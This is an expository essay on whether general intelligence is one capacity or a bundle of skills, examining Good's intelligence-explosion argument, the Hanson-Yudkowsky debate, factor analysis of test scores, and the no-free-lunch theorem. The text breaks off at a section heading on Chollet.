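# Is general intelligence one capacity or a bundle of specialized skills?

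## What the question means and why self-improving AI depends on it

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task. People have a good deal of it. Someone who has never seen a spreadsheet or a sailing boat, for example, can learn to use both. Researchers disagree about what underlies this ability. On the unitary view, one capacity drives performance on most mental tasks, so improving it improves performance on all those tasks. On the bundle view, intelligence is many separate skills, each of which has to be built or trained separately.

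Psychologists have argued about this question since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. The argument spread to artificial intelligence because the answer affects what to expect from machines that work on AI. If intelligence is one capacity, an AI system that becomes very good at designing AI systems will also get better at medicine and military strategy, and each new design will widen its lead in every field at once. If intelligence is a bundle of skills, the system could become a superb AI engineer but diagnose patients no better than before, until someone, possibly the system itself, separately teaches it medicine.

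An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, applies the contrast to one skill, prediction. If general intelligence is "compact", meaning that one algorithm can handle most real problems, then getting better at prediction in one field improves it in the others. If it is an "ensemble" of narrow problem-solvers, a system can predict well in a new field only by learning that field. The essay concludes that AI would take off considerably faster in a compact world, but it describes the whole analysis as unconfident, and part of it rests on a special assumption about how quickly the returns to better prediction diminish. The essay also considers an ensemble that makes new narrow problem-solvers as it needs them. Such a system would look much like a unitary one from the outside, so it makes sense to treat the two views as ends of a scale.

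### Good's argument

The reasoning that links this question to self-improving AI comes from a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called this process an intelligence explosion, in which each gain would speed the next until AI far exceeded human intelligence.

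Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had sketched a way to build such a machine. He thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce the intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton or better. People would then educate the machine, teach it how its own parts fit together, and ask it for a larger and far more economical design. Good took for granted the unitary view in about its plainest form, in which lizard, baby and Newton are points on a single scale and more spending raises a machine's place on it.

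Good considered that machines might hit a ceiling and remain merely very useful for jobs like retrieving information, but he thought there was probably no such ceiling. An editor of the volume was more doubtful, and suggested that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields because they draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, but his reasoning does not depend on the date.

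The argument depends on defining the machine as one that beats people at every intellectual activity. Such a machine would also beat them at machine design, and both sides can accept that step. But the definition assumes that all the machine's skills have passed the human level together, which is the point in dispute. A laboratory might well get some skills past that level long before others. If machine design were among the early ones, self-improvement could begin while the machine was still poor at much else, and it would remain an open question whether its other skills would then improve too. The same question arises with each later generation, because "even better machines" could mean machines that are better at design or better at everything.

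### Self-amplification and correlation

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) analyzed the argument step by step in *The Singularity*. He identified its most crucial assumption as the proportionality thesis, his term for the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because returns diminish, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers. Diminishing returns would make a large difference. If every generation is 10 percent more capable than the one that made it, 49 generations bring a hundredfold gain. If the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

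Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as a question about returns on investment and explains it with an analogy to nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces through fission. Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. If k is below 1, the chain reaction dies away. For AI, k is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. Yudkowsky defends the case for a high k, which he had debated at length with the economist Robin Hanson, but he also describes the opposite case, an "intelligence fizzle", in which each equal step in performance requires exponentially more computing. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind the intelligence explosion lack support, and that Chalmers's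 defense does not supply it. The unitary view cannot settle this disagreement, because even a single general capacity would fizzle if its k were below 1.

Chalmers then rebuilt the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires a self-amplifying capacity, which he labels G (unrelated to the psychologists' g). An increase in G must bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. The argument also requires another capacity, H, that people care about. For example, G might be programming ability and H some specific kind of reasoning. Good's version uses intelligence as both G and H, so the question of how the two are connected never comes up.

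The argument requires more of G than of H. A system with twice the G of an earlier one must be able to create systems with at least twice as much G as the earlier one could. H can depend on G more loosely. For any level of H, there only has to be some level of G high enough to guarantee it, so the argument would still work if a hundredfold rise in H required a thousandfold rise in G.

The argument fails if H does not increase with G at all. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, and his example is a runaway increase in programming ability that leaves a machine no better at solving scientific or social problems. He regards how far such capacities increase together as an open question, though he suspects that enough of them do. One of his reasons is that G and H need not increase in the same machine. It is enough if G increases along with the ability to *build* machines that have H, since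 a brilliant designer with no medical skill could still design a good doctor. So a bundle of specialized skills might also improve itself, one skill at a time, and how quickly it could do so depends on what AI research is like.

### Four claims that often pass for one

Discussions of general intelligence tend to conflate four claims: that scores on different tasks correlate, that one cause produces the correlation, that improving one skill improves the others, and that the capacity can improve itself. Any of the first three can be true even if the next one is false.

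Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a finding psychologists call the positive manifold. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical regularity in the scores, from "psychological g", a single capacity that would explain it. One can accept the regularity without accepting the capacity. The statistician Cosma Shalizi illustrates this with cars in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Across car models, price, weight, length, horsepower and several other traits all correlate with one summary dimension, roughly the car's size (gas mileage correlates negatively). But no one thinks a single underlying size factor produces the horsepower. Psychologists have proposed several ways in which mental test scores could likewise correlate without a single capacity behind them.

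A common cause of different skills does not guarantee transfer, which is improvement on untrained tasks caused by training on others. Far transfer is transfer to very different tasks. Training one skill improves the others only if it improves whatever they share. If fast nerve conduction lay behind every mental test score, for example, a person could still practice crosswords for years and get very good at them without changing their nerves, and so without raising their other scores.

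Skills can transfer widely without causing an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky points out that people have made compounding gains from agriculture, science and computers without ever being able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Even an AI with access to its own design might meet steeply diminishing returns.

Conversely, a machine could use its skill at AI design to improve that same skill, even if its other abilities neither correlate with it nor gain from it. Evidence for one of the four claims therefore supports another only with further argument. This matters because so much of the evidence concerns correlation, as test scores are far easier to get than results from training experiments.

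### How factor analysis works

Researchers usually study such tables with factor analysis, a family of methods for summarizing many correlated measurements with a few dimensions. These methods start from the correlation between each pair of tests, which is a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together in a perfect linear relation, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Five tests make ten pairs, and a square table can hold all their correlations. Shalizi had a computer generate the correlations below at random, allowing only positive values.

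| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1.000 | 0.399 | 0.683 | 0.774 | 0.241 | 0.782 |
| Test 2 | 0.399 | 1.000 | 0.403 | 0.251 | 0.002 | 0.279 |
| Test 3 | 0.683 | 0.403 | 1.000 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.814 |
| Test 4 | 0.774 | 0.251 | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.665 | 0.998 |
| Test 5 | 0.241 | 0.002 | 0.336 | 0.665 | 1.000 | 0.668 |

Each diagonal entry is 1 because every test correlates perfectly with itself. Shalizi produced the last column by generating scores for 1,000 imaginary test-takers to match these correlations, then using standard software to find the single factor that best accounted for them. A general factor is one statistical dimension that summarizes what a set of scores have in common. When the scores come from people's intelligence tests, it is called g. A test's loading measures how strongly the test is related to the factor,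 and here it is the correlation between the two. Test 4 correlates almost perfectly with the factor, and test 2 only weakly. Squaring a loading gives the fraction of that test's variation that the factor describes. The five squares average 0.559, so this one factor describes about 56 percent of the variation in the simulated scores.

A close relative, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the total variation as possible. The fraction it captures is the first-component share. The share usually comes out a little higher than the factor-analysis figure, because it also counts variation peculiar to single tests; for the table above it is just under 60 percent. (Some researchers, Krakauer among them, print the weights in the sum as "loadings". In his table of five tests, a weight of 0.45 amounts to a correlation of about 0.95.)

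There is a case simple enough to work by hand. Suppose there are k tests and every pair correlates at the same value, r. No test differs from any other, so the best weighted sum gives them all equal weight. Each row of the table then holds a single 1 and k − 1 copies of r, and adds up to 1 + (k − 1)r. That total is the table's largest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue here measures how much of the variation lies along one dimension, counting each test's variation as 1, so the eigenvalues of the whole table must add up to k. The other k − 1 of them equal 1 − r apiece. Dividing the largest by k gives the first-component share:

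share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five tests all correlate with each other at r = 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 and the other four are 0.5 each, for a total of 5. The largest eigenvalue's share of the total is 3/5, or 60 percent, and every test has a loading of about 0.77, the square root of 0.6.

The same formula can be rearranged as r + (1 − r)/k. With many tests, the share is therefore nearly equal to the typical correlation, while with few tests it overstates how closely the tests are related. Five uncorrelated tests still give a share of 20 percent, and two tests with a correlation of only 0.1 give 55 percent.

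Real correlations are never all equal, but the formula comes close if r is their average. Krakauer analyzed AI models' scores on four tests. For eight models from 2023 and early 2024, the average correlation was 0.90, and the formula predicts a share of 92.5 percent, while he reports 92. For four later models, the average was 0.43, and the formula predicts 57 percent, while he reports 64. Such a gap is expected because uneven correlations can only raise the share. Both samples are tiny, and the comparison checks only the arithmetic.

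Any set of positively correlated tests yields a component of this kind, with every test loading positively on it. This follows from algebra, whatever produced the scores. Shalizi repeated his random exercise a thousand times and found that a single factor described 47 percent of the variation on average. When he kept all the correlations between 0 and 0.5, the figure was still 29 percent. A general factor in real test results therefore shows only that the tests correlate, and establishing a common cause requires other evidence.

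A large first component also doesn't show that one dimension is enough. As the psychologist Eric Turkheimer argued in Cato Unbound (2007), tests can all correlate positively and still need any number of dimensions to explain them. Suppose four tests all correlate with one another at 0.4. Suppose another set has two verbal tests and two spatial tests, with a correlation of 0.8 within each type and 0.2 between types. The first component captures 55 percent of the variation in both sets, but the second component captures 15 percent when the correlations are even and 35 percent when the tests are grouped by type. A reader who saw only the 55 percent couldn't tell which set looked like one ability and which looked like two.

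### Where language models come in

Researchers can now study general intelligence in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as well as in people. They score and compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as a collection of math problems. Researchers can analyze a table of models' benchmark scores the same way they analyze a table of people's test scores, with the same limits on what they can prove.

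Unlike people, models also have a training process that engineers can alter and repeat. It begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, usually an enormous quantity of it. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure rewards success, making whatever worked more likely next time. The summary of the second International AI Safety Report, reprinted in *AI Safety* (2026), notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including refining models for specific tasks.

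That shift can help tell the two views apart. Pretraining develops many skills from the same text, so skills that improve together could have a common cause or could just be learned side by side. Reinforcement learning can target one skill. If rewarding a model for good programs improves only its programming, developers will have to repeat the work for law, chemistry and every other skill they want. If its legal reasoning also improves, with no legal training, then the gain has transferred. Such transfer from programming is what would let progress in AI design spread to the rest of a machine's abilities.

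## Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether there is a general key to intelligence

The best-known argument over whether gains in AI design would spread in this way is between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They debated in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts, a live debate from 2011, and Yudkowsky's report on the intelligence explosion. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden jump in one AI system's ability, over weeks or hours, that leaves it far smarter than anything else.

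Much of the debate concerned whether one small project could pull ahead of the rest of the world, which depends partly on what intelligence consists of. If a few design ideas could make a machine better at nearly everything, a small team might find them first. If a machine needs many thousands of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, a small team would have to outproduce everyone else, which Hanson considers very unlikely.

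### Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering the future toward outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, as the chess computer Deep Blue steered its games toward wins. "Cross-domain" means being able to do this in many domains. Deep Blue could only play chess, just as bees build only hives and beavers build only dams, but a human engineer can look at a hive and a dam and then design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes engineers from natural selection, which also works across domains, since it produced both bees and beavers, but takes more time and computation to reach good designs.

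The definition leaves open how many mechanisms do the work. An engineer whose brain held a thousand specialized modules would satisfy it as well as one whose brain ran a single algorithm. Yudkowsky presents it as part of his own theory and doesn't ask others to start from it. His evidence for something general comes from human evolution, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived several million years ago, and their brains have much the same design, though the human brain is about four times as large.
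2. People can do physics and build skyscrapers, and chimpanzees can't.
3. Natural selection cannot have favored these abilities directly, because none of our distant ancestors did physics or built skyscrapers.
4. So the changes that selection did favor, for the problems of hominid life, must also have brought ability in these other fields.
5. Those changes probably improved something general, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had happened to include one module for physics and another for architecture.
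6. A fairly modest change in an AI system's design might therefore improve its abilities across the board.

*General intelligence*, a page on the LessWrong site, adds that people are not perfectly general. They learn to walk far more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively the easier problem. But they are general enough to work out special relativity without any inborn ability for it.

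Yudkowsky also argues that the returns did not shrink as hominids got smarter. If each step in mental ability had required exponentially more work from evolution, later steps should have taken far longer than earlier ones. But evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. In a footnote, he calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". He also considers brain size. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so selection enlarges it only while the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it needs. In *New report*, a summary of the 2013 report, Yudkowsky infers that the benefit of extra tissue was rising as hominid brains grew, presumably because their wiring was improving.

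This evidence is relevant to how fast the returns grew, but much less so to how many abilities they covered. Selection depends on surviving offspring, so a single skill, if valuable enough, could have outweighed the disadvantages of a larger brain.

### Hanson's many tools

Hanson's first test case in 2008 was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed a set of computer tools that people would use to improve the tools themselves. By 1968 his team could show a thousand computer professionals a working mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. If any small group could rapidly become more capable by improving its own tools, Engelbart's had an excellent chance. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. In Hanson and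 Yudkowsky, Hanson concludes that most tools need a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubts that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

Yudkowsky thought feedback was the main reason human brains had taken over the world while Engelbart had not. By feedback he meant how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. This explanation is reasonable as far as it goes, since Engelbart's software did not change his engineers' brains, but the feedback could be confined to one skill.

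In 2011 Hanson turned his objection into a parody, the "betterness explosion". In it, someone hopes to discover a general theory of betterness, use it to become a better person, and then use those gains to improve the theory, until they can make anything better. Hardly anyone expects such a theory to exist. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a similar word, which just means being good at many mental tasks, and that a general theory of it would be unlikely to add much power. Readers of his blog objected that no mechanism could make both better tea and better cars, whereas one mechanism might well lie behind many kinds of thinking. Their objection is reasonable. The parody illustrates that a single word is no evidence of a single mechanism, but mental tasks might still share one.

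Hanson offered more direct evidence in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thinks most of the value in what people learn at school or on the job lies in many specific tools, and relatively little in the most general ones. He thinks the same is true of the advantages one company or nation has over another. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will be small because most tools are small.

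Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when a few big advances account for much of it, and he thinks it rarely is. For example, the best locomotives have improved in speed and efficiency in jumps since about 1800, but the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total gain. Similarly, the few most-cited academic papers get a relatively small share of all citations. This pattern is the same in every field, even mathematics, where one might expect a few deep ideas to dominate. Hanson granted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a lump, but he thought it was in line with other lumps in the previous 70 years of computing.

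Hanson suspected that people expect a simple key to intelligence because they picture someone like the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems to have been better than others in five ways rather than 100,000. He preferred to think about insects. He thought their intelligence consists largely of doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings, and he doubted that AI researchers could match it even with as much computing hardware as an insect has.

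Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. Evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates would particularly influence him.

### What people have that chimpanzees lack

Hanson agrees that human and chimpanzee brains differ only modestly, but he concludes that the crucial difference is people's ability to accumulate discoveries by copying one another. On his reading of the research, a person who grew up without culture wouldn't be much better at mental tasks than a chimpanzee. Copying requires watching someone closely, mapping their movements onto one's own, and controlling one's muscles finely enough to repeat them. Language helps too, and it needed a mouth that could control sounds more precisely. Each of these abilities was a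 modest improvement on something chimpanzees already had. Together they carried our ancestors past a threshold, after which culture could build up and humans advanced rapidly.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a book passage in which Hanson goes further. Hanson claims that the brain difference at first only allowed faster innovation and did not directly improve performance. He also claims that people are bad at most mental tasks that didn't matter to their ancestors, which directly challenges Yudkowsky's argument. For example, people can multiply eight-digit numbers, but slowly and with many mistakes. Hanson makes 15 such claims in one paragraph, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who found that the cited works don't support them nearly as strongly as Hanson states them.

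Culture clearly explains a great deal. A physics student starts from centuries of other people's work, which nobody could rediscover alone. But cultural learning doesn't seem like a specialized skill. A student of relativity must follow explanations and solve problems that the teacher never showed, not just copy the teacher's movements. And someone had to discover relativity before anyone could teach it. Hanson himself says that people have found it hard to teach culture to chimpanzees, despite some remarkable successes, and that chimpanzees probably lack something they would need. So individual brains do differ in their ability to learn, and the human ability works for an enormous range of subjects, which favors Yudkowsky on this point.

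But it doesn't show that human skills rise together. Learning physics doesn't teach someone to sail, and each subject still takes years. People may have one general way of learning and use it to build a bundle of skills, much like the ensemble described earlier that makes new problem-solvers as needed.

The threshold creates another problem for the inference from chimpanzees to AI. If human ancestors gained so much because they became able to accumulate culture, a species can make that gain only once. A second change of the same size might bring much less, and we can't tell how much from the single step between chimpanzees and humans. An AI system that learns from human writing has the benefits of culture from the start, so it can't repeat the jump.

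Hanson's own account is also hard to reconcile with his belief in smooth progress. In that account, several modest improvements let one species overtake all the others. Small improvements in design can therefore lead to a huge jump in results, so the effects of AI research could arrive suddenly even if the research advances by many small insights.

### Whether the economics of tools applies to learning

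Hanson's evidence is mostly about finished tools, whereas a learning algorithm is a way of making tools. A library is valuable for its thousands of particular books, but one printing press could have produced them all, and a better press would make every book cheaper. Similarly, a trained AI model might contain thousands of specialized tricks that its developers never had to write. Hanson could then be right that the value lies in many specialized tools, but wrong to infer that people must build them one by one.

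His historical examples do not settle the question. A locomotive does one job, so its history can't show whether a single improvement could help with many jobs at once. Citations measure how much attention a paper gets from other researchers, which is only loosely related to how much it improves performance. They also tend to undercount the most general ideas, because people stop citing an idea once everyone uses it.

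Hanson has better support for his claim that big insights usually need many small ones to make them work. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better*, a 2023 LessWrong post that scores both men's forecasts, leans toward his view that AI advances by many small insights, though it considers the question hard to judge. It cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said the language model GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter replied that the main difference was much more computing power and the engineering needed to use it, and predicted that a simple program would match GPT-4 within two or three years.

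The size of an innovation doesn't determine how many tasks it helps with. A small fix that makes training more stable can improve a model's French, algebra and programming at once, while a major advance in Go can leave other abilities unchanged. So even if Hanson is right that AI advances by many small insights, it doesn't follow that each insight helps with only a few tasks.

### Alexander's defense of the concept

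Critics of the intelligence explosion sometimes complain that it relies on a mystical essence of intelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, answered that intelligence only has to exist in the way that strength does. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, which means that he could beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, boxing and much else. People use one word for these abilities because someone who is better at one is usually better at the others. There may be no clear answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, or whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven, but Einstein was certainly smarter than a toddler.

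Alexander notes that verbal and math scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands. He also mentions that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. He thinks it is right to marvel both that the world's best chess player scored no higher and that someone selected only for chess scored in the top 1 percent.

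These correlations justify using the word, but they leave the cause open. Alexander therefore proposes that a brain is a mass of neural network that can learn almost anything. When an animal has no special instinct for a task, its skill depends on how big its brain is, how efficiently the brain is connected and how much chance it has to learn. He thinks AI works the same way. His title refers to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that adding computing power and training data works better than clever attempts to program understanding by hand.

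Alexander illustrates an intelligence explosion with a box of steroids that has a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger still. He uses the example to show that the idea is coherent, and leaves open whether an explosion will happen. The example also answers part of the bundle view. Opening the lid mostly takes a strong grip, but the steroids strengthen every muscle. One narrow skill can therefore improve all the others if it gives access to something useful for all of them. Similarly, in Alexander's AI example, a system that designs better computer chips makes more computing power available, which can improve a model at almost everything.

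According to a reply on LessWrong, intelligence is a useful concept for comparing people but probably doesn't work for AI. The reply uses the example of a "football quotient" that combines dribbling, shooting and other skills. This score would be a decent guide to human players, though it might describe goalkeepers poorly. If the test had a written part and a physical part, GPT-4 might do superbly on the written part but couldn't take the physical one, while a trained monkey might do fairly well on the physical part and fail the written one. Human abilities correlate partly because nearly everyone has working vision, long-term memory, language and motor control, but AI systems can lack any of these. For example, an AI agent that played the video game Minecraft could mine diamonds but couldn't build a house because its vision was so poor.

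This is a good objection to ranking every AI system on one scale, since it makes little sense to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car. It is weaker against Alexander's argument about chips. A commenter on the reply suggested that the amount of computation might play the same role for AI systems that the general factor plays for people. The commenter also thought the case for an intelligence explosion would be only slightly weaker if intelligence were a bundle of abilities. Developers can also add missing parts. Once they train a single model on images as well as text, poor vision is no longer a fixed limit. But they still have to add the part, which is roughly what the bundle view predicts.

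### How their expectations fared

Large language models surprised both debaters in some ways. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better* concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall, but commenters disputed several of its verdicts, and most of its questions were about more than generality.

Hanson's clearest mistake about generality was his optimism about Cyc, a project in which people entered facts about the world into a huge database by hand. In 2008 he considered it promising because he thought that AI systems learned slowly mainly for lack of knowledge. Yudkowsky expected it to fail. He proposed testing an AI system by replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before, but he thought Cyc would know almost nothing about the real world. Language models have since far surpassed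 Cyc without importing its facts. They also learned many subjects through one training method, which counts against the idea that people must build each competence separately.

But language models depend on vast amounts of human knowledge, which they get from text. Hanson predicted in the debate that the broad abilities of future AI would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", and this has held up well. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware. He guessed that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. Training the leading models has taken enormously more computing power than either machine had.

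The two men also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they learned. Yudkowsky expected their designs to stay so different that improvements to one would rarely help another. Hanson expected designs to converge, and most developers did adopt the same type of neural network, called the transformer. The LessWrong post credits Hanson with the better prediction, because an improvement to transformers can now help with speech, text and images. That is fair on the question of sharing, but the fact that a single improvement can raise many different abilities fits Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence much better than Hanson's.

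Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long. Yudkowsky also underestimated the pace of progress. In 2021 he wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalized "much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued to Hanson, and he took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than the cases he was sure of. Yet this generality came mostly from people training larger neural networks on more data, with little help from AI that improved itself. Yudkowsky had discounted the fourfold difference in brain size between people and chimpanzees because he thought that most of what separates them is "almost certainly algorithmic". If larger networks of much the same design gain ability across many subjects, size may have mattered more than he thought.

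## LeCun and Hassabis on whether human intelligence is general at all

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what makes people so versatile, but both assumed that people are. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who won the Turing Award, thinks this versatility is an illusion. In December 2025, shortly before leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people are highly specialized. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he gave chess as an example, saying that people are terrible at it compared with computers because the brain doesn't have enough memory to search through many possible lines of play.

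Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximate versions of Turing machines, idealized computers that can carry out any computation. In theory, then, they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

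LeCun gave a more mathematical version of his case in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them and reconnected them in a random order, LeCun thinks even an infant could never learn to see as well, because the brain's visual areas mostly connect neighboring points. He then treats each fiber as either on or off, which gives 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. A visual task assigns a yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. A brain could perform only a tiny fraction of them.

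The count is correct, but the limit it describes applies to every physical system, not just people. Nearly all of those tasks are random lists of answers, and no physical system could store even one such list. Hassabis's point about Turing machines is too weak because it would also count a 1980s home computer as general. With enough memory, that computer could run any program, but that doesn't mean it could work out the right program from examples. Hassabis's point about the 747 is better and is close to Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees.

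### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. In one version, a learner sees the correct yes-or-no labels for some examples and must guess the rest. Every learner gets exactly half of the unseen labels right, on average across all possible labelings.

For example, suppose two learners see whether it rained on the first two days and predict whether it will rain on the third. One always predicts the same weather as on day 2, and the other always predicts the opposite.

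| Rain on days 1, 2 and 3 | "Same" | "Opposite" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | right | wrong | 1 |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | right | 1/2 |
| yes, no, yes | wrong | right | 1/4 |
| yes, no, no | right | wrong | 1/2 |
| no, yes, yes | right | wrong | 1/2 |
| no, yes, no | wrong | right | 1/4 |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right | 1/2 |
| no, no, no | right | wrong | 1 |

If all eight sequences are equally likely, each learner is right in four of them. No rule could do better, because whatever happened on the first two days, two sequences remain, one with rain on day 3 and one without.

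Now suppose weather tends to last, so each change in the weather makes a sequence half as likely. The last column gives the resulting weights, which add up to 4.5. "Same" is right in sequences with a total weight of 3, or two-thirds of the time, and "opposite" is right one-third of the time. Every sequence is still possible, but "same" is now the better learner. So the theorem rules out a best learner over all possible worlds, but not over worlds with some structure. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a much more general result of this kind, in which simpler patterns are more likely.

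Real data seem to have this sort of structure. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained vision networks on the images. The networks predicted well, even though neighboring pixels were unrelated. Goldblum and colleagues attribute almost all of this success to a preference for simple solutions, which language models also have, even before training. The vision networks have the local wiring LeCun described in his example of the scrambled eye. That wiring didn't suit these data and may well have hindered the networks, but it didn't stop them from learning.

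*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the theorem. It argues that general learning always depends on assumptions, because a learner that does well in structured worlds is still suited to particular worlds. That is true, but the assumptions can be very broad. If simple patterns are more likely than complex ones in physics, medicine and machine design, a learner that assumes this can be good at all three. The same learner would fail on random noise, but that doesn't matter for an intelligence explosion.

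### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The universal intelligence that Hassabis mentioned has an exact definition. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted to measure "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and arrived at this formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

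- π is the agent, which can be a person, a program or anything else that chooses actions based on what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the rewards define the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
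- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.
- Υ(π), the weighted total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for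 the weights. This is a serious objection, since other weights could rank the same agents differently.

No one can compute the score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. But Hutter worked out which agent would score highest. This agent, AIXI, considers every computable environment, updates the probability of each as observations come in, and plans accordingly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Legg and Hutter, notes that a more specialized algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. As the set of tasks broadens, though, AIXI is bound to win eventually.

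AIXI is the purest example of the unitary view, since one short recipe covers every task, but it would need unlimited computing power. Genewein and colleagues point out that just adding computing power to brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. Breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently, with better starting assumptions and shortcuts. Such shortcuts can be specific to one field, so machines with limited computing power might need a large bundle of them.

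Legg and Hutter's formula is compatible with both views. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities like reasoning and planning, whatever those turn out to be, and an agent's score depends only on how much reward it gets. Yudkowsky's definition is similar in this respect.

### Chollet's efficiency of learning

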